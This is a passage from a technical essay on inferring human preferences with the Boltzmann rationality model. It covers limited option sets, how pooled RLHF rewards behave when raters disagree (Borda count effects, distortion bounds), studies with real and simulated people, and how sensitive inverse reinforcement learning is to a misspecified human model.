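B3 does the most harm. A customer might arrive late, find only soup and a stale sandwich, and take the soup. The assistant doesn't know about the sandwich and thinks salad and curry were still available. The customer would have preferred either to soup, so they chose the worst dish on the assistant's list. If soup is also the saltiest, the assistant will infer that the customer likes salt. In B2, the assistant's list includes every option the customer had, so it normally contains something worse than their choice, which limits the damage. That protection disappears if the customer had only one option, like the salad lover who sees only soup on seven days out of ten.

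The B3 average is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because a few terrible trials produced most of it. The worst had a regret of 24.7, while the median regret was zero in every class. The argument for why B3 can go so badly wrong is more convincing than the average. The lists in these trials were also random, whereas people overlook things for reasons. In a separate simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so walked through lava when stopping short would have been better. This one plausible oversight led to a regret of 0.67.

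### A longer list or a shorter one?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards a long list, because a long list makes B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They imagine someone using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have shown it any movement, it will conclude that they like spilling coffee.

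Their proofs assume a person who always picks the best option available. If the robot's list contains only options the person had, the person's choice is also the best on that list, so the robot never rules out what the person wants. At worst, the list contains only that choice, and the robot learns nothing. If the list contains options the person didn't have, the robot can become certain of the wrong goal.

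Jonnavittula and Losey build a short list by starting from the person's own movements and adding versions with slightly more noise, fewer commands or steadier joystick inputs. Comparing these versions shows the robot that the person spilled less coffee than they would have with less effort. Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm, and it estimated the intended goals more accurately than a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything. But the researchers had made each task too difficult for the students to demonstrate properly, and a short list should do best in that situation.

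The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. B2 and B3, the two classes with appreciable average regret, both involve a better option that was on the robot's list but that the person didn't have. A short list of options the person certainly had avoids both classes. A long list protects mainly against B3 and would still mislead an assistant about the salad lover. So if a wrong conclusion is worse than a slow one, the short list seems better, as long as the person certainly had every option on it.

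Freedman and colleagues found that leaving options out tended to make the robot overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot too cautious. The difference may arise because the proof assumes the person never makes an error, whereas the robots in Freedman and colleagues' study allowed for errors.

A robot can't simply wait for the person to demonstrate everything they can do, because people teaching it avoid their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a person with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse movement in 50 demonstrations.

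In econometrics, *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) supports a version of the short list. It shows that an analyst can get reliable estimates by using a person's past choices as their consideration set, if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and their choice probabilities stay the same between occasions. An assistant could do this by comparing only dishes the customer has already ordered, which would keep it from treating a dish the customer has never seen as one they rejected. This wouldn't help with the salad in the side cabinet. The customer has ordered that salad three times, so it would be on the list for all ten days.

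## When the spread is disagreement between people

Developers of language models usually have a few choices from each of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit one Bradley–Terry reward to all the raters' comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the model to score highly on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy observations of one shared truth. If 57% of raters prefer an answer, the fitted reward describes a single person who slightly prefers it and often wavers, even though there may be no such person.

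Developers can rarely check this against their data. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes each, as Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Visitors also write their own prompts, so hardly anyone will have judged the same pair twice.

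### Agreement within and between raters

For *WORLDJEN* (2026), Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits had seven people compare videos that six models generated from 50 prompts, 750 pairs in all. One rater judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 673 (89.7%). Different raters agreed on only 66.9% of pairs on average.

If the raters shared the same values and were equally reliable, two of them should agree about as often as one rater agrees with their own earlier answers. The 89.7% self-agreement would make sense if each rater had a steady favourite in every pair and picked the other video by mistake about 5% of the time. Those mistakes alone would make two raters disagree on 10% of pairs, but they disagreed on 33%. For that much disagreement, their favourites would have to differ on about 29% of pairs.

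This estimate depends on one person, who co-authored the study and may have remembered some of the videos. If the other raters were less consistent than this person, differences in taste would explain less of the disagreement.

Inbasekar and colleagues pooled all 2,696 votes into a single Bradley–Terry fit. To see what pooling can do, suppose the two videos in every pair differ by the same amount and β = 1. Agreement of 89.7% then implies a difference of 2.85, and agreement of 66.9% implies 1.33. An observer who mistakes disagreement between people for noise will therefore think the videos differ by less than half as much as they do for this rater.

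### Sixty people against forty

Pooling can also get the direction wrong. Suppose a canteen has to choose between a hot curry and a mild one for 100 customers. Sixty of them prefer the hot curry by 3, and forty prefer the mild one by 10. Everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and answers once. The expected share of votes for the hot curry is

$$0.6 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{10}} \approx 0.57$$

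The log odds put the hot curry ahead by 0.29, but the average difference in utility is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so the mild curry is better on average.

The error arises because someone who prefers the mild curry by 10 already picks it 99.995% of the time, so their vote would hardly change if they preferred it by 100. If the forty preferred the mild curry by only 3, the hot curry would become better on average, by 0.6, but its share of the vote would rise by only two percentage points, to 59%.

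More customers wouldn't help, because a population in which everyone prefers the hot curry by 0.29 would produce exactly the same 57%. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any continuous model of how people choose, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which option has the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues note one exception, where the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with the difference in utility.

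### A Borda count in disguise

With only two options, the pooled reward follows the majority of votes. With more, it follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single Bradley–Terry reward gives this ranking when people's answers depend on something missing from the data, such as who is answering.

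The proof is short. Fitting the reward means adjusting each option's score until the model predicts the right overall win rate for that option. If option x has score r(x), the best fit satisfies

$$\text{Borda}(x) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(z))}}$$

where z is a random alternative. The right-hand side increases with r(x), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every option its own score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, well before anyone trained a language model.

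A Borda count tends to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of users, who value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but the highest Borda count. At β = 1 they win only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, but at β = 2 they win 59%. More reliable answers make the problem worse here because they make a weak preference count almost as much as a strong one.

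The count also depends on which alternatives people see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, the option with the highest pooled reward changes when a third answer makes up 4% of the sampled answers instead of 2%, although nobody's preferences have changed. They tested for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 306 of them, and the top option in 136. However, they estimated each political group's rewards by applying a version of the Boltzmann rule to that group's answers. The survey figures therefore show that rankings can depend on how often options appear, even with realistic numbers, but not which option would be best on average.

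Disagreement is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild further condition, the pooled reward ranks options in the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. These conditions might roughly hold for answers that differ mainly in clarity. They fail for the curries because a few people feel much more strongly about one option than most people do about the other.

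Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Trained on pooled feedback, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time, but a few may miss information they need to afford college.

Raters can also disagree because they had different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a data set in which raters favored helpful answers in half the comparisons and harmless ones in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpful half scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on 52% of these prompts, compared with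 4% for the model trained on the harmless half and 25% for the model trained on both.

They then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. When they ranked answers by the bottom of each range, the harmful answer ranked higher on 13% of jailbreaks, down from 32% when they used the average score. The model's accuracy at picking helpful answers on ordinary prompts stayed at 66%. In this case, recording the disagreement was useful even though the model had no information about its cause.

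### How bad it can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage. They scale everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with the same β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means that users could get as little as a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

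When each person makes just one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For example, suppose β = 10 and 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison splits 50–50, so the votes give no information about which answer is special. The special answer's average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other answer. But a method that has only these votes must guess, and if there are many answers, it will almost certainly miss the special one.

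Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show an upper limit of twice the expression, which is lower than the square once β exceeds about 4. The table uses the lower of the two upper limits.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
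|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, which can make things much worse. Suppose most people love an answer that the original model almost never gives. The trained model can't give it often either, so it will mostly give one of two others. If raters mostly compared those two with the popular answer, their scores depend on how often each one beat it, not on which one people prefer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β and, depending on how the developer picks the pairs to compare, can even be unlimited.

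An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It trains the model so that its answers win, on average, at least half of comparisons against those of any other model that stays equally close to the original. No other method can guarantee less distortion.

These results all concern worst cases. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much real users lose, but they show that more votes of the same kind can't rule out a large loss. The same applies to Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from a single Bradley–Terry fit.

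### What it takes to learn the average

Knowing more about the raters helps, but Shirali and colleagues prove that it comes at a price. Suppose every question goes to a panel with one member from each type of user. For the curries, that could mean three people who prefer the hot curry by 3 and two who prefer the mild one by 10. Now keep only the unanimous panels. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds that a unanimous panel chose the hot curry are

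$$\exp(3 + 3 + 3 - 10 - 10) = \exp(-11)$$

Dividing −11 by the five members gives −2.2, exactly the average difference in utility. But this panel would agree on the mild curry only about once in 9,400 attempts, and on the hot curry about once in 560 million.

Asking less divisive questions would waste fewer answers, but some waste is unavoidable. Shirali and colleagues study methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With more than three types of user, any such method that is guaranteed to find the best model for the average user, given enough data, must discard every question on which the panel disagrees.

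In a test with three simulated types of user, training on unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers redrew the answers to each question until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the answers they threw away. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical. That uses all the data, but the developer has to know each rater's type.

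Aiyer and Shao consider asking each person the same question several times. If β is known and the answers are independent, the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. This sounds cheap, but the number also depends on β. One of their methods estimates a person's preference from w votes for the hot curry and l votes for the mild one as

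$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{w}\right) - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{l}\right)\right]$$

With ten answers from each customer, this method would still put the hot curry ahead on average, by about 0.3. Putting the mild curry ahead would take almost 50 answers each, even if the answers were independent. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times could be used to recover the average from a single answer per person, under further assumptions about how people decide.

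### Should the average decide?

So far, we have treated the option with the highest average utility as the right answer, but that is a moral choice. It means that a preference of 10 in one person outweighs a preference of 3 in another. The numbers in the curry example are also comparable only because we assumed that everyone has the same β. If the forty were ten times as careful, with β = 10 and a preference of 1, they would vote the same way, but the hot curry would be better on average by 1.4.

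Shirali and colleagues give an argument for averaging people's utilities. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves their choices unchanged, and under weak conditions, weighted averages are the only way to combine people's utilities that always ranks the options the same after such a change. This excludes, for example, the rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person. But the argument doesn't require equal weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They call the choice of weights a social and policy question.

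Halpern and colleagues point out that people can reasonably care how benefits are distributed. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the answer that treats everyone alike. However, multiplying requires a utility scale with a meaningful zero, which can't be inferred from comparisons.

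The Borda count has defenders too. Alipour and Goyal note that it is the only voting rule with a certain set of desirable properties, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. The Borda count also doesn't prevent a divisive result when there are only two options, since it picks the hot curry even though forty people can't stand it.

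Intensity shouldn't decide everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Also, if a chatbot's developer asked people how strongly they felt and averaged the replies, anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. The Borda count limits how much one person can gain this way, but a voter can still help their favourite by falsely ranking its main rival last.

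A developer who wants to ignore the strength of people's preferences should do so deliberately, because a pooled Bradley–Terry reward doesn't ignore it consistently. Sixty percent of customers prefer the hot curry, but it gets only 57% of the votes because people with milder preferences make more mistakes. Strength of preference counts a little when it is weak and hardly at all once it is strong. This is hard to defend as either equal votes or equal concern for everyone's welfare.

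It is often best not to make one choice for everyone. If the canteen can cook both curries, or a chatbot can learn whether a user likes long summaries, nobody has to weigh one group against another. Shirali and colleagues see a case for a single model when it can't tell users apart, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

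## How the Boltzmann assumption performs with real and simulated people

Developers can rarely check the Boltzmann rule against ordinary choices, because nobody knows for certain what people wanted when they made them. Games make this easier because the score shows what players are trying to achieve, so an observer can compare their moves with the rule's predictions. Experimenters can also give people a goal and test whether the rule recovers it from their choices. With simulated people, the experimenter knows both the goal and the errors but has to invent the errors.

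### Players who repeat their mistakes

In the computer game Overcooked, two players cook soup in a small kitchen and deliver it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used recordings of real pairs playing in three kitchen layouts. A player has six possible actions at each moment, including staying put. In all three layouts, neither a Boltzmann model that knew the scoring rules nor a model of perfect play predicted the next action better than random guessing.

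The trouble is that the rule doesn't account for people's habits. It gives each sequence of actions a probability proportional to exp(β × total reward), so under the rule a player's past actions don't help predict the next one once we know the current state of the kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan show players who returned to the same situation several times in a game and took the same inferior action each time, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a better one.

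Their alternative applies the rule to policies. A policy π is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. The person follows policy π with probability

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

and each action the observer sees makes the policies that would produce it more likely. This model predicted players' actions nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to imitate recordings of other people. The policy model needed no recordings except the current game up to that point.

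Suppose a customer values soup over salad by 1, and β = 1. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, they will order salad tomorrow with probability 0.27, even if they have ordered it four times in a row. But if they instead chose once, with the same odds, between always having soup and always having salad, then after seeing them order salad once, we know they will order it again tomorrow.

This matters even more when the assistant doesn't know which dish is better. Suppose either soup or salad is better by 1, and the assistant starts with even odds on which. If it treats every lunch as a separate Boltzmann choice, each salad multiplies the odds in favour of salad by 2.7, and ten in a row bring them to about 22,000 to 1. If all ten come from one habit, they provide only as much evidence as a single choice, so the odds should be 2.7 to 1.

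The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann rule look worse than it should. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which a model of someone trying to score is unlikely to predict. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those moments out, the Boltzmann model predicted better, although the policy model and behaviour cloning still beat it. Another model, which had no information about the score, had rivalled those two only because it kept predicting "stay". The researchers also set β to 10 for both of their models, rather than fitting it to the players, because simulated players scored almost nothing at lower values.

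They go too far in arguing that nobody can use the rule to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known. A model can predict badly and still identify the best option, provided that people choose that option more often than any other. The players with bad habits are a problem because they don't choose the best option most often.

### Building houses in Minecraft

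Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) compared eight models of people building houses in a version of Minecraft. They recorded five people over 18 sessions, and an experienced player assisted in half of the sessions. The builders could see a blueprint of the house, so the researchers knew the goal. Two of the models simulated a builder whose only goal was to finish the house, and one of those approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning.

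Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. The table shows cross-entropy for people building alone. It includes both goal-driven models and the most accurate model of every other kind.

| Model | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
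| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 12.23 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, so giving each one equal probability would have scored about 9.9. The Boltzmann approximation did worse because it gave almost no probability to actions that people often take.

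A lower β would have improved the predictions, since β = 0 is the same as guessing evenly among the actions. But it would also have made the simulated builder act more randomly, and real people seem to be slow for other reasons. The imitation models, by contrast, predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. Adding planning brought their pace close to that of real people, partly because the researchers chose a setting that produced that pace.

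They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight simulated builders. The assistants trained with the two goal-driven models did worst, and those trained with the models that combined imitation and planning did best.

In one trial, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with the new assistant, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and broke fewer blocks with the new assistant than they did alone. This is good evidence that a realistic model of people can produce a useful assistant. But no participant worked with an assistant trained on a Boltzmann model, so the trial doesn't show how much less helpful one would have been.

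### What raters are comparing

When people compare clips of behaviour, developers usually apply the Boltzmann rule to the sum of the rewards in each clip. But people may instead be judging regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available, as W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022).

Suppose two equally long clips each show a delivery robot that hasn't yet delivered anything. In one the robot drives straight towards a distant customer, and in the other it circles outside a customer's door. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip, because that robot is doing as well as it can while the other is wasting time. But if the only reward so far is a small penalty per second, the Boltzmann rule predicts an even split for any β, because the rewards in each clip add up to the same total.

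Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned with the regret model led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. They kept the logistic curve and changed only its input, so an observer can be right about the form of people's noise and still infer the wrong reward.

### Two small studies of inference from people

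*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether estimating β from a person's own behaviour helps, compared with setting it to 1. The researchers told seven people, aged 21 to 58, what to value in a grid world. For each of five sets of values, the participants gave five demonstrations and made five comparisons between routes. The controls for the demonstrations were unreliable, so people often failed to go where they meant to.

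The researchers estimated β from four sets of values and used it to infer the fifth. The fitted β led to better inferences than β = 1 with demonstrations, but made no real difference with comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the computer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

The study included only seven people, and the researchers deliberately made one kind of feedback hard, which is where we'd expect fitting β to help. They also knew the participants' true values because they had assigned them, which an assistant could hardly do with customers at the canteen. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to estimate β in practice remains an open question.

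In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. An observer had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Players tended to allow too little for gravity, and they often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could therefore infer the wrong location.

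The researchers pooled the recordings into one model of human play. They then gave the observer a mixture of that model and a near-optimal pilot, and raised the human share step by step. The error in the inferred position fell as the human share rose, and small flaws in the model did not cause huge errors. This is encouraging, but the test moved the observer's model directly towards the truth, which may not happen when a developer corrects one bias and misses another.

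### Biases in simulation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much an observer could learn from biased people if it knew their bias. They simulated people who make systematic errors, such as looking only a few steps ahead, overrating the chance of good outcomes, or caring only about the best moment of an experience. The simulated people acted in 20 small random worlds, and the observer had to work out which of 64 possible rewards they were pursuing.

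Biased people could be more informative than perfectly rational ones. With the longest recordings, every bias except one had some strength at which an observer who modelled it correctly learned more than it could from a rational person. (The exception combined loss aversion with reduced sensitivity to large gains and losses.)

A simulation of a driver merging into traffic shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all four rewards the observer considered, so the observer learned almost nothing by watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. Seeing whether the driver did this gave the observer about half the information it needed to identify the reward. Chan and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, Boltzmann choices identify the reward completely while perfectly rational choices reveal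 nothing, for the same reason that we can't tell how much a customer likes soup if they always choose it.

Using the wrong model had a much larger effect than the bias. An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 often did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Chan and colleagues measured this by log loss, the negative natural log of the probability that the observer finally assigned to the true reward.

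Despite that result, the observer's best guess may have been better than chance. Suppose an observer has two candidate rewards. If it keeps even odds, its log loss is 0.69. If it watches the person, becomes 99% sure of one reward, and is right four times out of five, its average log loss is 0.93, which is worse because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. That penalty is reasonable for an assistant that acts on its own without checking, but too severe for one that asks before ordering.

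An observer that modeled the right type of bias but at the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer that modeled the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better.

### Biases that a fitted β can and cannot absorb

Chan and colleagues fixed β in advance, so some of the damage they found may come from overconfidence. Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations in which the observer first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β did almost as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 if the people were very noisy.

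They then added systematic biases. In demonstrations, fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared only about the best moment, but not with optimists. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than an observer that knew the exact bias.

The canteen shows why short-sightedness can look like noise. Suppose a customer counts tomorrow's effects at half their real value. If two dishes differ only in how the customer will feel tomorrow, every difference shrinks by half, and an observer can correct for this exactly by halving β. But suppose chips are better by 1 today and salad is better by 1.5 tomorrow. Chips then seem better by 0.25 to the customer, who chooses them 56% of the time if β = 1. Salad is better by 0.5 overall, but an observer who assumes any positive β will conclude that chips are better.

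Optimism is harder to handle because it changes only some choices. If a daily special is worth 10 on one day in five and nothing otherwise, and soup is always worth 3, the special is worth 2 on average, which is 1 less than soup. An optimist with β = 1 who puts the chance of a good special at 65% would value it at 6.5 and order it over soup 97% of the time. If we calibrate β on this person's choices between soup and salad, which involve no luck, we get 1 and nothing seems wrong. But we get about −3.5 from their choices between the special and soup, using the true average values.

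In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the best-fitting β stayed about the same across rewards for short-sighted people but varied widely for optimists. When optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model did not fit the behaviour well under any reward.

With extremely short-sighted people, the fitted β was stable and the model matched their behaviour closely, but the observer still did worse than one that knew the bias. Nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well, so the observer had little basis for choosing between them. A developer who checks only how well the model predicts choices would miss this failure.

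### Why a low β is the safer mistake

Overestimating β did more harm in these simulations than underestimating it. A short proof shows why. Let r be the true reward and β̂ the value that the observer assumes. Suppose the person picks option c although another option, c\*, is better by d. The probability that the observer's model gives to this choice under the true reward is

$$P(c \mid r, \hat\beta) = \frac{e^{\hat\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\hat\beta r(y)}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\hat\beta r(c)}}{e^{\hat\beta r(c^*)}} = e^{-\hat\beta d}$$

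The inequality holds because the sum in the denominator includes c\*. A single mistake can therefore make the true reward look exponentially less likely as β̂ grows.

If the person picks the best option, no term in the denominator is larger than the numerator. With n options, the probability is then at least 1/n for every β̂ ≥ 0. A low β̂ can't make the true reward look very improbable after a correct choice, and it limits the damage after a mistake. (Ghosal and colleagues state something stronger, that the true reward always fits a perfect chooser's behaviour at least as well as any other reward. That isn't true in general, because a reward that puts the chosen option even further ahead fits better. The asymmetry doesn't depend on it.)

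Suppose earlier evidence puts the odds at 100 to 1 that a customer values soup more than salad by 1, rather than salad more than soup by 1. The customer's β is 1, so they choose salad about once in four lunches even if they prefer soup. After one salad, the odds for soup should fall to 37 to 1. An observer that assumes β = 10 moves to 220 to 1 in favour of salad, while one that assumes β = 0.1 moves only to 90 to 1 in favour of soup. The second observer is less easily misled by one lunch but learns more slowly. Starting from even odds, it would need 46 more soups than salads to reach 100 to 1 for soup, whereas an observer with the right β would need five.

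Underestimating β can also lead an observer to ask the wrong questions. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations taught a robot most at the start, but Ghosal and colleagues show that this depends on β. When simulated people were equally noisy in everything they did, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. A noisy person giving a demonstration can pick from a huge range of options, most of which reveal little, whereas the robot can choose two informative options for a comparison.

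In another simulation, people compared routes with β = 10 and demonstrated them with β = 0.1. A robot that assumed β = 1 for both gave the comparisons too little weight and the demonstrations too much. Correcting β was especially important when the robot chose its questions. So the advice to err toward a low β makes most sense when the observer can't choose what it sees, or when β is about equally uncertain for every kind of feedback.

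### How large the errors can get

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how much misspecification, meaning a difference between the model and how people actually behave, the Boltzmann model tolerates when the observer has unlimited data. If a person takes every available action at least some of the time, the model is guaranteed to find a reward with the correct best plans if, and only if, the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation. The exact frequencies and the value of β don't matter.

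Ranking all plans correctly requires much more than finding the best ones. The person must follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, although the observer may have the wrong β. Suppose soup is worth 3 to a customer, salad 2 and a sandwich nothing, but the customer chooses soup on 50% of days, the sandwich on 30% and salad on 20%. An assistant that assumes the Boltzmann rule will correctly rank soup first, but it will also rank the sandwich above salad, so when the soup runs out, it will order the worst dish.

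Skalse and Abate show that a model that assumes people never make mistakes is not robust to any misspecification. This makes it even more fragile than the Boltzmann rule, and is a good reason to prefer the latter.

In these results, an inferred reward either passes or fails. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the size of the error. Its scale runs from 0, where two rewards rank all plans in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means the rewards are roughly unrelated.

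Boltzmann inference provably can't guarantee an error below 0.5 if the observer has the person's discount rate even slightly wrong. (The discount rate is the number a person multiplies a reward's value by for each step they have to wait.) Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering the canteen and takes away 1,000 for leaving on the next step. With a discount rate of 0.9, the later penalty counts as 900 when the person enters, so the two terms cancel and the person behaves as if neither existed. With a rate of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, so every visit loses 10 points, which could outweigh any ordinary preference about lunch. Reward functions with and without these terms therefore fit the same behaviour at a rate of 0.9, but rank plans very differently at 0.91.

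A slightly wrong model of the outcomes of actions causes the same problem. Suppose there is a bonus of 1,000 if the special is good and a penalty of 1,000 if it is bad. These cancel out if the special has a 50% chance of being good, but they average 20 if the chance is 51%.

Even with those parameters right, small errors in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, a customer takes soup 50.25% of the time if soup is better than salad by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if salad is better by the same amount. An observer who is off by half a percentage point may therefore rank the dishes in the wrong order. The scale counts this as the largest possible error, even though the customer loses only 0.01 per lunch, because it ignores how much is at stake overall. Results like this sound worse than they are when the real differences are small, but they are more worrying if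 the observer later uses the inferred reward where much more is at stake.

### A bound on the error, and its conditions

Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case. They show that when actions can vary continuously, for any recorded behaviour there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions the observer happened to record.

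Under two further conditions, they can bound the average error. If θ is the true value of the unknown part of the reward and θ̂ is the observer's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person meets. If D falls by half, so does the bound.

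One condition is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, is roughly that the logarithm of every choice probability curves downwards by at least an amount c as the reward changes. Hong and colleagues explain this intuitively: once an option becomes less attractive as the reward changes, it can't become more attractive again while the reward keeps changing in the same direction.

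The value of 2/c depends heavily on how large a difference between the options the observer allows for. For a Boltzmann choice between two dishes with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing soup. If the observer knows that neither dish is better by more than 1, then 2/c is about 10. If the observer allows for differences of up to 5, then 2/c is about 300, because p(1 − p) is tiny when one choice is almost certain.

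Random taps violate the log-concavity condition. Log-concavity requires the logarithm of the probability of choosing salad to fall ever faster as soup improves, but random taps keep that probability from falling below a fixed level. The bound therefore doesn't cover a customer who sometimes taps at random if soup may be far better than salad.

In simulated grid worlds and Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues gave people a poor understanding of how their actions worked, a short time horizon or too little practice. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the model got worse. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine log-concavity, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank plans in opposite orders. These are fair objections to the theorem as a general guarantee, but the experiments still show that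 small errors in the model don't always cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### When a fitted β is good enough

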